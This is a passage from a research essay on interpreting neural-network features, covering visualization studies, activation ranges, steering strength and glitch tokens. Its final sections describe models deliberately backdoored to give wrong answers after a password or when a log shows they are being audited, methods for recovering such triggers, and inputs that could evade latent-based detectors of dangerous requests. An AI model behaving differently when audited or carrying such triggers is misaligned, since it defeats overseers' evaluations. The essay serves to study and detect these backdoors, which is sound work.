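A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only 6 percent of the variation in activations, but is enough to score 92 percent on the easiest pairs. The participants may have understood the units much better than this, since real activations don't follow a bell curve exactly and people make careless mistakes. But the published scores are also consistent with a correlation this low.

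### Covering part of a photograph

One of the main arguments for optimization is that it separates causes from correlates. If so, people who have seen a unit's synthetic images should be good at predicting how the unit responds when part of a picture is covered. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this with 323 online participants in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered part of each with a square patch. They placed the patch where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose which copy activated the unit more.

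Participants who saw synthetic references were right 68 percent of the time. Those who saw photographs, photographs blurred except for the most important patch, or a mixture of photographs and synthetic images were right 66 or 67 percent of the time. Participants who saw no references scored 60 percent, perhaps because people can often guess that covering the main object matters more than covering the sky. Two of the researchers did the task themselves and scored 68 to 73 percent with references and 62 percent without.

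This result is more damaging to synthetic images than the earlier one, because the task should have suited them. Using them as references improved people's performance by only eight percentage points, and ordinary photographs helped nearly as much. However, the result mainly counts against the idea that people can learn causes by looking at such images. Someone who replaces a trigger's tokens and measures the activation does not have to rely on intuition.

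### Photographs from further down the range

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports a much larger study, with more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks. Natural references helped people more than synthetic ones in every network. This included one trained to resist adversarial images, which researchers had expected to produce clearer synthetic images. With natural references, people chose correctly about 80 percent of the time.

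They then made the task harder for two of the networks by taking the photographs to choose between from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of activations, while still taking the references from the extremes. Even at the 99th percentile, accuracy with natural references dropped sharply and accuracy with synthetic references fell close to chance. The units that were easiest to predict at the extremes were not necessarily easy to predict at these lower activations.

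In the idealized table, someone who scores 82 percent at the extremes still scores 70 percent at the 99th percentile. A fall to near chance is steeper than that, so people may have mostly learned to recognize the very strongest photographs. But these networks differed from the one Borowski and colleagues used, and synthetic references had been less helpful in them from the start.

The harder task might be unfair if a unit's strongest responses formed a separate group with its own cause. Zimmermann and colleagues checked for this and found that activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, so they expected the less extreme photographs to involve the same behavior. But this shape doesn't rule out a separate group. The sum of two bell curves of equal size and width has a single peak if their centers are no more than two standard deviations apart, and a small group of unusual photographs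 in the tail may produce no visible bump.

*Feature Accentuation* makes the choice difficult in a different way. The two options are parts of photographs that the network represents as about equally similar to a target image, but only one activates the unit. Someone who has learned only the unit's general theme should find this hard, because both options may fit it. The same idea would work for text. A test of the "example" neuron could use pairs of passages that both introduce examples, only one of which activates the neuron strongly.

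Triggers are both unnatural and extreme, and these experiments let us roughly separate the two problems. Synthetic references did worse than natural ones at the outset, which extremity alone does not easily explain, because the natural references were extreme too. Accuracy with natural references then dropped when the test photographs became less extreme, and unnaturalness cannot be the cause of that drop.

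### Rating triggers for 60 latents

For text, Cardoso and colleagues asked people to rate triggers rather than predict activations. They used 60 SAE latents from Gemma 2 2B: their 50 mostly difficult ones, plus ten that optimized prompts had activated more strongly than any dataset example. Three raters, including one of the researchers, saw an explanation of each latent, its top examples, and three prompts in random order, one each from GCG, GCG with a fluency penalty, and ADAPT. A rating of 1 meant no discernible pattern, and 5 meant an obvious pattern that matched the examples.

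GCG's prompts with higher activations tended to get higher ratings (correlation 0.645). Prompts that exceeded the dataset maximum nearly always contained a recognizable pattern, but the relationship was less clear at lower activations. The fluency penalty did not noticeably improve the ratings, but ADAPT's prompts were rated significantly higher. The raters agreed moderately well, scoring 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

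This is good evidence against the worry that the strongest triggers mostly activate a latent through accidents unrelated to what it responds to in natural text. Gibberish can contain the right pattern, and forcing the optimizer to write fluently may not make that pattern easier to see. The correlation is probably somewhat inflated, since adding ten latents from the top of the range increases the differences between latents.

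However, the raters already knew what to look for. Someone who has just read an explanation about magnets and a page of examples will notice "magnet" in a jumble of tokens but might otherwise have missed it. The study therefore measures how well triggers agree with the strongest natural activations, not whether someone who sees a trigger can predict which ordinary passages activate the latent, or how strongly.

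The scale also gives lower scores to triggers that reveal something new. A prompt received a 4 if it had a clear pattern that differed from the examples, such as the same topic in another language. A prompt whose pattern appeared in neither the explanation nor the examples might well score lower, even if that pattern described the latent better.

Latent 10681 in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 1 2B may be such a case. Researchers had labeled it "something is prohibited" based on its top examples and an automatic explanation. When they ran EPO on it, they got prompts that were more about meetings, and they concluded that their first interpretation was wrong.

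The case shows that triggers can make researchers reconsider a label, but it doesn't establish that "meetings" is the right one. The original labels were quick impressions, so a more careful reading of the top examples might have led to the same correction. The researchers also maximized how far the model's internal state lay along the direction the latent adds when the autoencoder rebuilds that state (its row of V in the SAE equations), rather than maximizing the latent's activation directly. An input can score highly on that measure without activating the latent very strongly.

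Comparing the latent's activations on two sets of ordinary held-out passages could settle the matter. One set would discuss prohibitions without meetings, and the other meetings without prohibitions. If only the passages about meetings activate the latent, the trigger led to a more accurate label. If both sets do, the latent may respond to something they share, such as official language, or it may be polysemantic.

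### Top examples can mislead without being strange

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found that natural text can produce a convincing but wrong label for a neuron. The sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, an early language model from Google, usually seemed to share a simple concept, but the top sentences from a different corpus could suggest an unrelated one. The neuron actually encodes something far more complex than a single concept.

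Bolukbasi and colleagues give two main reasons for the illusion. Each corpus covers only a narrow range of possible sentences, so the same neuron has different material to respond to in each. BERT also tends to place similar sentences close together in its internal space. If a cluster of similar sentences extends further along some direction than the rest of the corpus, those sentences will fill the list of top examples for that direction and look coherent even if the direction represents nothing in particular. The illusion also appeared for combinations of neurons, so using directions instead of single neurons does not automatically avoid it.

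A more varied corpus should help with the first problem. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the neurons it studies are less vulnerable because they predict a particular next token and the prompts are drawn from the Pile. Each set of top prompts came from at least two of the Pile's collections. This is useful evidence that the strongest responses are consistent across kinds of text, but the paper leaves responses outside the top range to future work.

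Exaggerated triggers don't come from a corpus, so they are a reasonable way to check whether a feature's label depends on one. But like top examples, they show only the feature's strongest responses.

Plots of only a feature's strongest responses can misrepresent how it responds overall. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) plots the strongest activations of several latents from an unusual type of autoencoder. One latent responds to words such as "world" and "global" on one side and to "believe" and "think" on the other. The paper warns that leaving out the weaker activations can create an apparent gap between groups where the full data might be continuous. For another latent, which responds to possessive pronouns, 99 percent of 128,000 sampled activations were below 0.00002, so a plot of the strongest activations can leave out almost all of the data.

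### How a rare kind of input takes over the top

A feature's strongest responses can differ from most of its responses even if the corpus is enormous and perfectly representative. Suppose that two kinds of passage activate a feature. The common kind makes up 99 percent of them and has an average activation of 1. The rare kind makes up 1 percent and has an average activation of 2. If activations of each kind become exponentially rarer as they get stronger, the shares of passages above a level t are

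common kind: 0.99 e^(−t)

rare kind: 0.01 e^(−t/2)

The rare kind starts far behind, but its share shrinks more slowly.

| Activation above | Passages out of a million | Share of the rare kind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1% |
| 4 | 19,500 | 7% |
| 8 | 515 | 36% |
| 12 | 31 | 80% |
| 16 | 3 or 4 | 97% |

Someone who reads the top 20 of these million passages will see about 17 of the rare kind and label the feature accordingly. But the rare kind makes up 1 percent of the passages that activate the feature and contributes only 2 percent of its total activation.

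Searching more text makes the top examples less representative of what usually activates the feature, though it gives a better estimate of the highest activation natural text can produce. If only 10,000 passages activated the feature, the top 20 would contain about four of the rare kind, enough to notice but not enough to determine the label. An optimizer's prompts would be less representative still, even if they were all fluent, because it searches for even higher activations.

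None of this happens if the two kinds of passage activate the feature equally strongly on average. The rare kind then makes up 1 percent of the examples at every level, and the top 20 will probably contain none of it. Comparing examples from several levels shows which situation applies, but looking only at the top doesn't.

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found that neuron 136 in ResNet-50 responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. The photographs that activate it most would therefore not suggest dogs. Neuron 140 changes less. It mostly responds to birds throughout its range, but to different types of bird at different levels, so a label based on its strongest responses would be too specific but not completely wrong.

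The lower activations also matter to the network's predictions. Oikarinen and Weng set each neuron to zero in turn and measured how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on every photograph in a test set. The 100 photographs that activated a neuron most, 0.2 percent of the set, accounted for only 1.5 percent of the total change. The top tenth accounted for 31 percent and the top half for 77 percent. A photograph among the top 100 mattered almost eight times as much as an average one, but there were too few to make up much of the total. The measure treats changes that improved a prediction the same as changes that worsened it, so it doesn't show how much a neuron helps.

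*Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) reports a similar result for image networks. Hiding a lower range of activations changed predictions about as much as hiding the highest range. This suggests that weak and moderate activations aren't just noise, at least in these networks.

Instead of one label per neuron, Oikarinen and Weng use a weighted sum of several concepts:

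predicted activation = w₁ × P(concept 1 | x) + w₂ × P(concept 2 | x) + …

where P is the probability that the concept is present in image x. The weights come from fitting the whole range of activations. For neuron 136, the sum includes 2.78 times the probability of a snowmobile and 2.60 times the probability of skis. Such an explanation gives a number for every input, so one can test it against held-out data directly. A label like "snow" leaves open how strongly the neuron should respond to a husky on a snowy road.

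### Sampling across activation levels

Anthropic's 2023 paper on dictionary learning, published in the Transformer Circuits Thread, examined SAE latents from a one-layer language model at several activation levels. One latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 percent of the model's training tokens. Arabic script accounts for 81 percent of all the tokens that activate the latent. That share rises to 98 percent where the activation is above 5 and falls to 25 percent where the latent is barely active.

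Nearly all of the strongest activations are on Arabic script, but only a quarter of the weakest are, so looking only at the strongest would make the label seem more precise than it is. Even 25 percent is about 190 times the share of Arabic script in the training text, so the label is still informative over the whole range. A second latent, for DNA sequences, showed the same pattern. All ten random examples with an activation above 6 were DNA, while weaker activations often were not. The "example" neuron is similar, with mixed responses below 5.

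Anthropic argues that strong activations matter most. In a one-layer model, a latent's effect on the output is approximately proportional to its activation, so a weak activation on the wrong text has little effect. Most of the Arabic latent's total activation comes from Arabic text. But the researchers acknowledge that they have no conclusive argument for larger models. They also deliberately chose easy cases, since a program can recognize Arabic characters or long strings of A, C, G and T without understanding the text.

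The argument also depends on how quickly activations become rarer as they get stronger. In the example with two kinds of passage, weighting by activation raises the rare kind's share only from 1 to 2 percent. For the Arabic latent, weighting favors the label, because Arabic text is common among the strong activations and those are large enough to make up most of the total. One has to add up a feature's activations to find out which case it belongs to.

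Some newer tests of SAE latents sample the whole activation range. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does so for a model that predicts protein structure. Each trial mixes four pieces of input that activate a latent with one that does not, and the evaluator has to find the odd one out. The trials cover each tenth of the latent's activation range that contains any data. Evaluators did significantly better than chance for 61 of 141 latents, when about seven would do so by luck. This is clear evidence of structure, but the test found no recognizable pattern across the range for the other 80 latents.

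The average over all ten levels can still hide where an explanation fails, so reporting a score for each level is better. For language models, *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* partly does this by scoring explanations separately on the top examples and on random fragments. A combined score can be high just because the top examples are very different from random text. If five passages have an activation of 10 and five have 0, an explanation that only distinguishes the two groups predicts their activations perfectly, but it doesn't explain how passages with activations between 2 and 8 differ.

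*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested explanations that GPT-4 had written for neurons in a language model. It found that many texts that fit an explanation leave the neuron inactive (low precision) and that many texts that activate the neuron do not fit the explanation (low recall). Adding a trigger to the evidence might correct either problem, but one would have to measure precision and recall again to find out.

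### Fresh text of the same kind

An explanation can also fail on text similar to the examples it was based on. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often a latent activates on new text that closely resembles its examples. For each latent, they collected 15 passages from 2 million tokens: the ten with the strongest activations and five from lower in the range, with a preference for higher activations. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote ten similar texts from these passages alone. The latent's sensitivity is the fraction of the new texts that activate it.

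Leaving out a written explanation was sensible because, if the new texts had to fit one, a low score might only mean that the explanation was bad. In early tests, adding automatically generated descriptions also made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because the descriptions were too general.

In a large SAE for Gemma 2 2B, most latents did well. But of 1,347 latents with high scores on a standard test of interpretability, 82 responded to no more than half of the new texts, and 23 to no more than a fifth. To check whether the new texts were poor examples, the researchers mixed 62 that had failed to activate their latents with real examples and unrelated texts, without telling the human judges which was which. The judges rated 79 percent of the failed texts indistinguishable from the latent's examples, compared with 83 percent of the real examples, so the latents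 had evidently failed to respond to text that people thought fit.

Average sensitivity was lower in larger autoencoders, at 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. One known cause is absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a more general one on some inputs. A latent for mathematics might be inactive on algebra because a separate algebra latent is active there. Anthropic's Arabic latent has this kind of gap. It is inactive on some instances of the Arabic word for "the", and another latent for Arabic script is active on exactly those instances.

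These averages probably make latents look more reliable than they are. Tian and colleagues left out latents that were too rare to provide 15 examples and latents that often became inactive in shortened examples. Together, these exclusions removed 79 percent of the latents in the largest SAEs. The test also counts any activation as a success, however weak, so it doesn't show whether activation strength is predictable.

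The result means that a correct description of a latent's strongest triggers may predict too many activations on other text. An optimizer might help to find out why. If a latent is inactive on a text that seems to fit its label, one could search for the smallest change that activates it. Adding one particular word might be enough, which would mean the latent tracks something narrower than its label suggests. If a phrase has to be removed instead, that would suggest something in the phrase suppresses the latent.

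*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examines latents that are active on a simple prompt but inactive after someone adds compatible adjectives to its noun. To distinguish a weak match from suppression, it uses the number that the autoencoder computes before turning negative values into zero, since the final activation is zero in both cases. A value near zero suggests that the longer prompt only matches the latent weakly, while a strongly negative one suggests that something in the prompt suppresses the latent.

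### Mapping responses around an optimized image

Neuroscientists have used optimized images as starting points for measuring a neuron's weaker responses. They record from neurons in a monkey's ventral stream, the series of brain areas that monkeys and people use to recognize objects. A program changes an image step by step, keeping the versions that produce the strongest response from a neuron, until the response peaks. In *Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream*, Wang and Ponce (2022) then moved away from the peak in many directions through a space of computer-generated images and recorded how the response changed.

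The responses fell smoothly along a bell-shaped curve as the optimized image was changed. Measuring this decline is a much better use of the image than treating it as a picture of what the neuron detects, because it shows which changes matter and how quickly the response falls. In recordings of this kind from two monkeys, the peaks were also sharper in later visual areas, and the optimizer needed more steps to reach them.

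A sharp peak makes the optimized image less informative about ordinary ones. If the response at a distance d from the peak is proportional to e^(−d²/2w²), where w is the width, it falls to 61 percent of the maximum at one width, 14 percent at two and about 1 percent at three. If natural images lie three widths away, we can learn little from measurements near the peak about how the neuron distinguishes between them.

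The neuron may also have other peaks. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* reports that most neurons in the visual cortex respond strongly to pictures of unrelated objects. One neuron might respond to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. These pictures may share a visual property that people don't notice, or the neuron may respond to several separate properties. A map around one optimized image can't show which is true, because it covers only images near it.

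The inputs that activate a feature least can also be informative. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* compared the images that activate neurons in visual area V4 most and least. For many neurons, the least activating images had features just as coherent as the most activating ones, such as a different arrangement of contours or another combination of colors. This kind of structure can appear in an SAE latent's values before thresholding, or along a plain direction in the model's internal state, but not in the latent's final activations, where everything below the threshold becomes zero.

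One could make a similar map for a text feature by replacing tokens in a trigger and recording every activation, including the low ones. A 12-token trigger has 66 pairs of positions, so with 32 substitutes at each position, testing every double replacement takes 66 × 32 × 32 = 67,584 prompts, slightly fewer than EPO tries in a single search. If the activation stays high after most replacements, the feature probably responds to something fairly general in the trigger, but if it almost always drops to zero, the trigger is an isolated peak.

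Most of these prompts would be as strange as the trigger, so we would also need a map made from natural text. To make it, we could take a passage that activates the feature at a typical level and replace its tokens with substitutes that are likely under the model, to see which words matter there. If the same words matter in both maps and have similar effects relative to the starting activation, the trigger is a good guide to the feature's ordinary responses. If the maps differ, the one from natural text should determine the label.

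## What a feature does to the output, and what deployed models actually read

No trigger, however strong, shows what its feature does to the output. A latent might be active on every passage about magnets and still have no effect, for example because other latents already carry the same information.

### Strong activation, weak influence

Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, define a latent's influence on an answer as the amount by which the answer's score falls when one sets the latent to zero. Testing every latent separately would be slow, so they use an approximation:

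influence ≈ activation × change in the answer's score per unit of activation

A strongly active latent therefore has no influence if the second factor is zero. The experiment used reading-comprehension questions that Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly. The researchers zeroed either the most active or the most influential latents in one layer, and counted the answers that remained exactly right.

| Latents set to zero | Still right, most active zeroed | Still right, most influential zeroed |
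|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% |
| 10 | 92% | 51% |
| 20 | 85% | 39% |
| 30 | 75% | 38% |

Zeroing the ten most influential latents eliminated almost half of the answers, while zeroing the ten most active eliminated 8 percent. The comparison somewhat favors influence, because the influence ranking used the same answers that the test scored. Even so, most of the strongest activations evidently contributed little to these answers.

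Some latents seem to specialize in either reflecting the input or affecting the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, projected each latent's direction directly onto the model's vocabulary and listed the 20 tokens it promotes most. A latent gets a high input score if the tokens that activate it most are on this list. It gets a high output score if amplifying it after the neutral phrase "In my experience," makes a listed token much more likely. Among 6,800 latents from two Gemma 2 models, few scored highly on both. High input scores were common in the first half of the layers and high output scores in the last third.

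One latent in the eighth layer of a Gemma model activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is 0.000005. A trigger for it would probably be full of "primary" and lead to an accurate label, but that label would be almost useless for predicting what the model writes. A latent in layer 22 has the opposite profile. Amplifying it makes the model write about hair, but none of the tokens that activate it most are on its list of hair words, so its triggers might well lead to a different label.

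A low output score doesn't prove that a latent is useless, because an early latent may work through later ones in ways that a direct projection onto the vocabulary misses. The score also comes from a very strong intervention, ten times the largest activation of any latent at that point in the text.

*Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) treats detecting a concept and changing the model's behavior as separate problems. Drechsel and Herbold built features for concepts chosen in advance, such as grammatical number or the gender of a pronoun, in ten models and across 15 tasks. Features built from the model's internal states were best at detecting a concept, but the output changed most with features built from gradients, which show how a small change would affect the prediction. When the same simple averaging method was used for both, gradients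 with respect to the internal states had about twice as much effect on the output as the states themselves.

Part of this difference comes from timing. A state reflects the word "she" only after the model has read it, but an intervention must act before the model writes it. When Drechsel and Herbold selected SAE latents from the states just before the relevant word, the average effect on the word's probability rose from 5 to 7.5 percentage points. This is still far below the gradient methods, so timing doesn't explain the whole gap. Maximizing a feature's activation tests only what the feature detects, so a successful search gives no reason to expect a large effect on the output.

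### Turning a feature up

Steering means changing a feature's value while the model runs. The usual method adds a multiple of the feature's direction v to the internal state h:

h′ = h + αv

Another method, clamping, fixes an SAE latent at a chosen multiple of its maximum activation. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, took these maximums from Neuronpedia in its main results. "Five times the maximum" therefore depends on the corpus used to find the maximum, as an activation ratio does.

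Many well-known steering demonstrations use activation values that no natural text has produced. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, reports that interesting results typically required clamping a latent outside its observed range. The researchers mostly used between −10 and 10 times the observed maximum. At around 100 times, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. Most triggers are far milder, exceeding the dataset maximum by a few times at most.

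The useful range of steering strengths can be narrow. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), steering with a latent for the health effects of coffee worked well at a factor of 5, gave unexpected results at 6 and broke the output at 8.

Steering also often needs a minimum strength to have an effect. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 2 2B with each of 100 latents linked to unsafe requests, at strengths from 0.25 to 20. For 88 of the latents, some strength raised the refusal rate by at least 10 percentage points, and the lowest strength that did so was never below 2. Their keyword test caught only 57.5 percent of refusals, so the true thresholds are probably lower. The strengths are also not multiples of each latent's maximum, so it is hard to say how many of these effects would occur at natural values. The researchers excluded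 about 24 percent of the outputs at this layer because they were too degenerate.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) offers an explanation for such curves. In its simplified model, steering multiplies each token's probability by e^(αm), where m measures how strongly the direction favors that token, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose "happy" starts at 1 percent with m = 1, "ecstatic" at 0.1 percent with m = 1.5, and every other token has m = 0.

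| Steering strength α | "happy" | "ecstatic" | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 6.8% | 1.9% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 34.7% | 42.2% | 76.9% |
| 8 | 15.4% | 84.1% | 99.5% |
| 12 | 2.4% | 97.6% | 100.0% |

The probability of the concept as a whole rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off. The probability of "happy" rises and then falls because probability shifts to "ecstatic". Someone who tested only strength 12 would conclude that this direction hardly promotes "happy", although it promotes the word a great deal at moderate strengths.

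Taimeskhanov and colleagues found mostly the same shapes in eleven language models. They used directions for 12 concepts, such as joy and mathematics, and computed each as a difference between average internal states rather than taking it from an SAE latent. The damage to the models' general predictions at first grew with the square of the strength, so doubling a weak intervention roughly quadruples the damage. At very high strengths the damage leveled off because the models normalize their internal states, so once αv is much larger than h, the output depends on v and hardly at all on the prompt.

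Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found a different curve. They steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors, including personality traits, writing styles and impersonations of famous people, and had GPT-4.1 grade the answers. For most behaviors, the trait became more visible as steering strength increased, peaked at low to moderate strength and then faded, while coherence fell throughout. Both results can be right because the two studies measured different things. A model that writes "joyful" over and over puts nearly all its probability on the concept of joy, but a grader may no longer see a joyful answer. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also saw departures from the S-shape where punctuation became the most likely next token.

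### Effects that exist only at the extreme

Clamping a latent to five times its maximum natural activation may produce an effect that never appears at natural values. The simplest cause is a threshold. Suppose a latent's activation a never exceeds 10 in natural text, and a later neuron computes ReLU(0.2a − 3). The neuron outputs 0 at a = 10, but 7 when the latent is clamped to 50. Clamping therefore changes the model's output in a way that the latent never does in natural text.

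Strong steering can also act through other latents, so some of what looks like one latent's effect may come from others with similar directions. Khan and colleagues found that latents whose directions lie close to many others tend to need less strength, which they attribute to steering also pushing along those nearby directions. If two directions have a cosine of 0.3, adding 50 along one also adds about 15 along the other. An ordinary activation of 5 would add only 1.5, perhaps too little to matter.

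In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call an unnatural state created by an intervention harmless if later computation ignores whatever is unnatural about it, and pernicious if it activates a hidden path or changes behavior in untested situations. Even a pernicious state can produce exactly the behavior that the researchers predicted. The two are hard to tell apart in a real network because, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out, nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason.

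Keeping every value within its natural range reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Grant and colleagues imagine natural states that fill a circle of radius r. If an edited state takes its horizontal position from the rightmost point and its vertical position from the topmost one, both values are within their natural ranges, but the state lies √2 × r from the center, outside the circle. All three common methods they examined produced edited states that were further from the natural distribution than natural states were from one another.

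The opposite mistake is to conclude that a latent does nothing at ordinary values, when its effect may be too small to see in the sampled text. If a latent raises a token's probability tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.01 percent, the token will still almost never appear in a few dozen sampled answers. It is better to compare the probabilities directly.

I would therefore start from natural passages where the latent is active, set it to zero or to another value it takes in similar passages, and record how the next-token probabilities change. One can then raise the value step by step to the trigger's activation and check whether the effect stays in the same direction. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) adds the sensible safeguard of interpreting an effect only while the model still gives well-formed answers.

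One advantage of triggers over steering in this kind of test is that the model reaches its internal state, however odd, by processing tokens. A researcher can run the model on the trigger, then run the same prompt with the latent set to zero. Any difference in the output comes from the latent. If the output hardly changes, the latent has little effect for that prompt, even at an extreme activation. If it changes a lot, the researcher still has to repeat the test on ordinary passages, because the rest of the trigger may have made the output unusually easy to change.

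### Odd text in ordinary use

So far, "ordinary" has meant the kind of natural text found in a corpus, but deployed models also read typos, error messages, database fields and the output of other programs. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) notes that researchers calibrate steering almost entirely on single chat messages, while the models later work as agents that read tool descriptions, tool results and long transcripts. The paper discusses an earlier study that compared the effect of steering in chat and agent settings at a single strength. If the effect follows an S-shaped curve as strength increases, the ratio between the two settings can depend heavily on the strength chosen, so the paper measures the whole curve in both.

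Some tokens in a model's vocabulary rarely appear in its training data. Training does little to adjust the model's internal vectors for these undertrained tokens, so its response to them is partly arbitrary. *From Where Words Come* (2026) looked for undertrained tokens in three coding models. In StarCoder2, 44 percent of them came from variable names or parts of variable names. In the other two models, which have larger vocabularies, most were non-Latin words or characters. A programmer or a speaker of the right language could still easily type one of these strings.

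*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that describes "fort awesome" as a library of icons. When the space is removed, the tokenizer turns "fortawesome" into a single token, and the model describes a game about building forts instead. Tokens that cause such errors are called glitch tokens. The researchers asked models to repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies, and 17 percent of tokens in Llama 3.1 8B and 12 percent in the much newer Qwen3.8-27B failed at least one test. This standard is strict, since a model may understand a word and still miscount its letters.

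They repaired most of these failures without changing the model. For each glitch token, they searched for other tokens that spell the same text and substituted those before the input reached the model. Across ten models, this fixed 85 percent of the glitch tokens on average. So most of the failures were caused by the particular token rather than the word it spells.

Optimizers may tend to select such tokens. Melamed and colleagues suggest that the rare tokens in optimized prompts are potentially undertrained and give the search a stronger signal, though they did not test this. Building on the repair method, one could check a trigger by spelling its text with different tokens and measuring the activation again. If the activation drops sharply, the trigger depended on a quirk of one token, and its meaning is probably a poor guide to the feature.

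An optimizer chooses tokens directly, so it can find a trigger that no text would produce. Users send text, which the tokenizer splits by fixed rules. In Qwen3.8-27B, "rastructure" is a glitch token, while "Infrastructure" is a single, normal token. If an optimizer placed "Inf" and "rastructure" side by side, the resulting text would reach the model as "Infrastructure", without the glitch token. Researchers should therefore check that a trigger's tokens stay the same when converted to text and back before they claim that anyone could send it.

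### When the rare input is the thing to find

Some searches aim to find an input that almost never occurs. ContextBench, by Graham and colleagues, includes ten models that they or other researchers trained to behave abnormally when a planted trigger is present. Some give wrong answers to science questions after a password, and others do so when a system log indicates that someone is auditing them. Another becomes hostile when given news headlines from after a certain date. The task is to find the trigger knowing only the bad behavior. A typical sample of natural text would be nearly useless for finding the password.

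The optimizers mostly failed at this too. EPO recovered a one-token password in 5.1 percent of cases and GCG in 2.5 percent, a difference of perhaps one or two prompts in a sample of about 50. Neither recovered a password of two or three tokens. Graham and colleagues explain that the search gets no reward until the complete phrase appears, as with a detector that needs all its cues at once. Trying every token in the vocabulary would find a one-token password without an optimizer, but a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens has about 66 billion possible pairs.

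EPO never reproduced the audit trigger either, and its attempts at the headlines scored only 1.1 out of 10 for matching the intended kind of headline. Some attempts mentioned relevant events, including one that the model's trigger training had not covered. In other cases, EPO produced the bad behavior without the trigger, such as by replacing the question with a different one. A strong effect on the output therefore doesn't prove that a search has found what the developers planted.

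Graham and colleagues trained a probe to recognize the audit trigger from the model's internal state, then had EPO maximize the probe's reading instead of the probability of a wrong answer. The resulting prompts were much closer to the real trigger and caused wrong answers nearly 100 percent of the time. An internal signal probably helps because it can rise when a prompt only partly matches the trigger. But training the probe required examples of the trigger, so this experiment doesn't show that the method could find an unknown one.

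### Fluent triggers or any reachable input

Graham and colleagues argue that fluent triggers are more likely to occur in deployment, harder to detect and more revealing of how the model works. The first claim is reasonable for conversation but holds less well for all other model input. A service may receive the same unreadable product code thousands of times a day, even though the code's cross-entropy is very high. Even a string that occurs in only one of every 10 million requests will appear about 100 times a day in a service that handles a billion requests daily.

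The competing view is that any input matters if somebody can send it. This is the natural position in security, because an attacker chooses the input regardless of how often other people write it. But to count as something an attacker can send, a trigger has to survive tokenization, pass any input filters and still work after the instructions and conversation that normally come first. Most optimizers test a short prompt on its own, so a high activation there doesn't show that the trigger meets any of these conditions.

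Each view fits a different quantity. If P(x) is how often the input x occurs in deployment and e(x) is the size of the effect that concerns us, the two quantities are

average effect = Σ P(x) e(x)

worst case = the largest e(x) among inputs that someone can send

A bizarre trigger usually has almost no effect on a latent's average behavior, but it can determine the worst case. Someone checking whether a latent's label describes customers' conversations needs the average, and should estimate it from a sample of those conversations. Even a fluent trigger counts toward that average only as often as people write something like it. If the same latent is used to detect dangerous requests, the worst case matters too, because users may look for strings that activate it constantly or keep it from activating.

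In a search for planted triggers, how fluent the candidate text should be depends on what the developers might have planted. Requiring readable text should help find a trigger that is a news headline, since it rules out many strings that could not be headlines, but it could exclude a password made of random characters.
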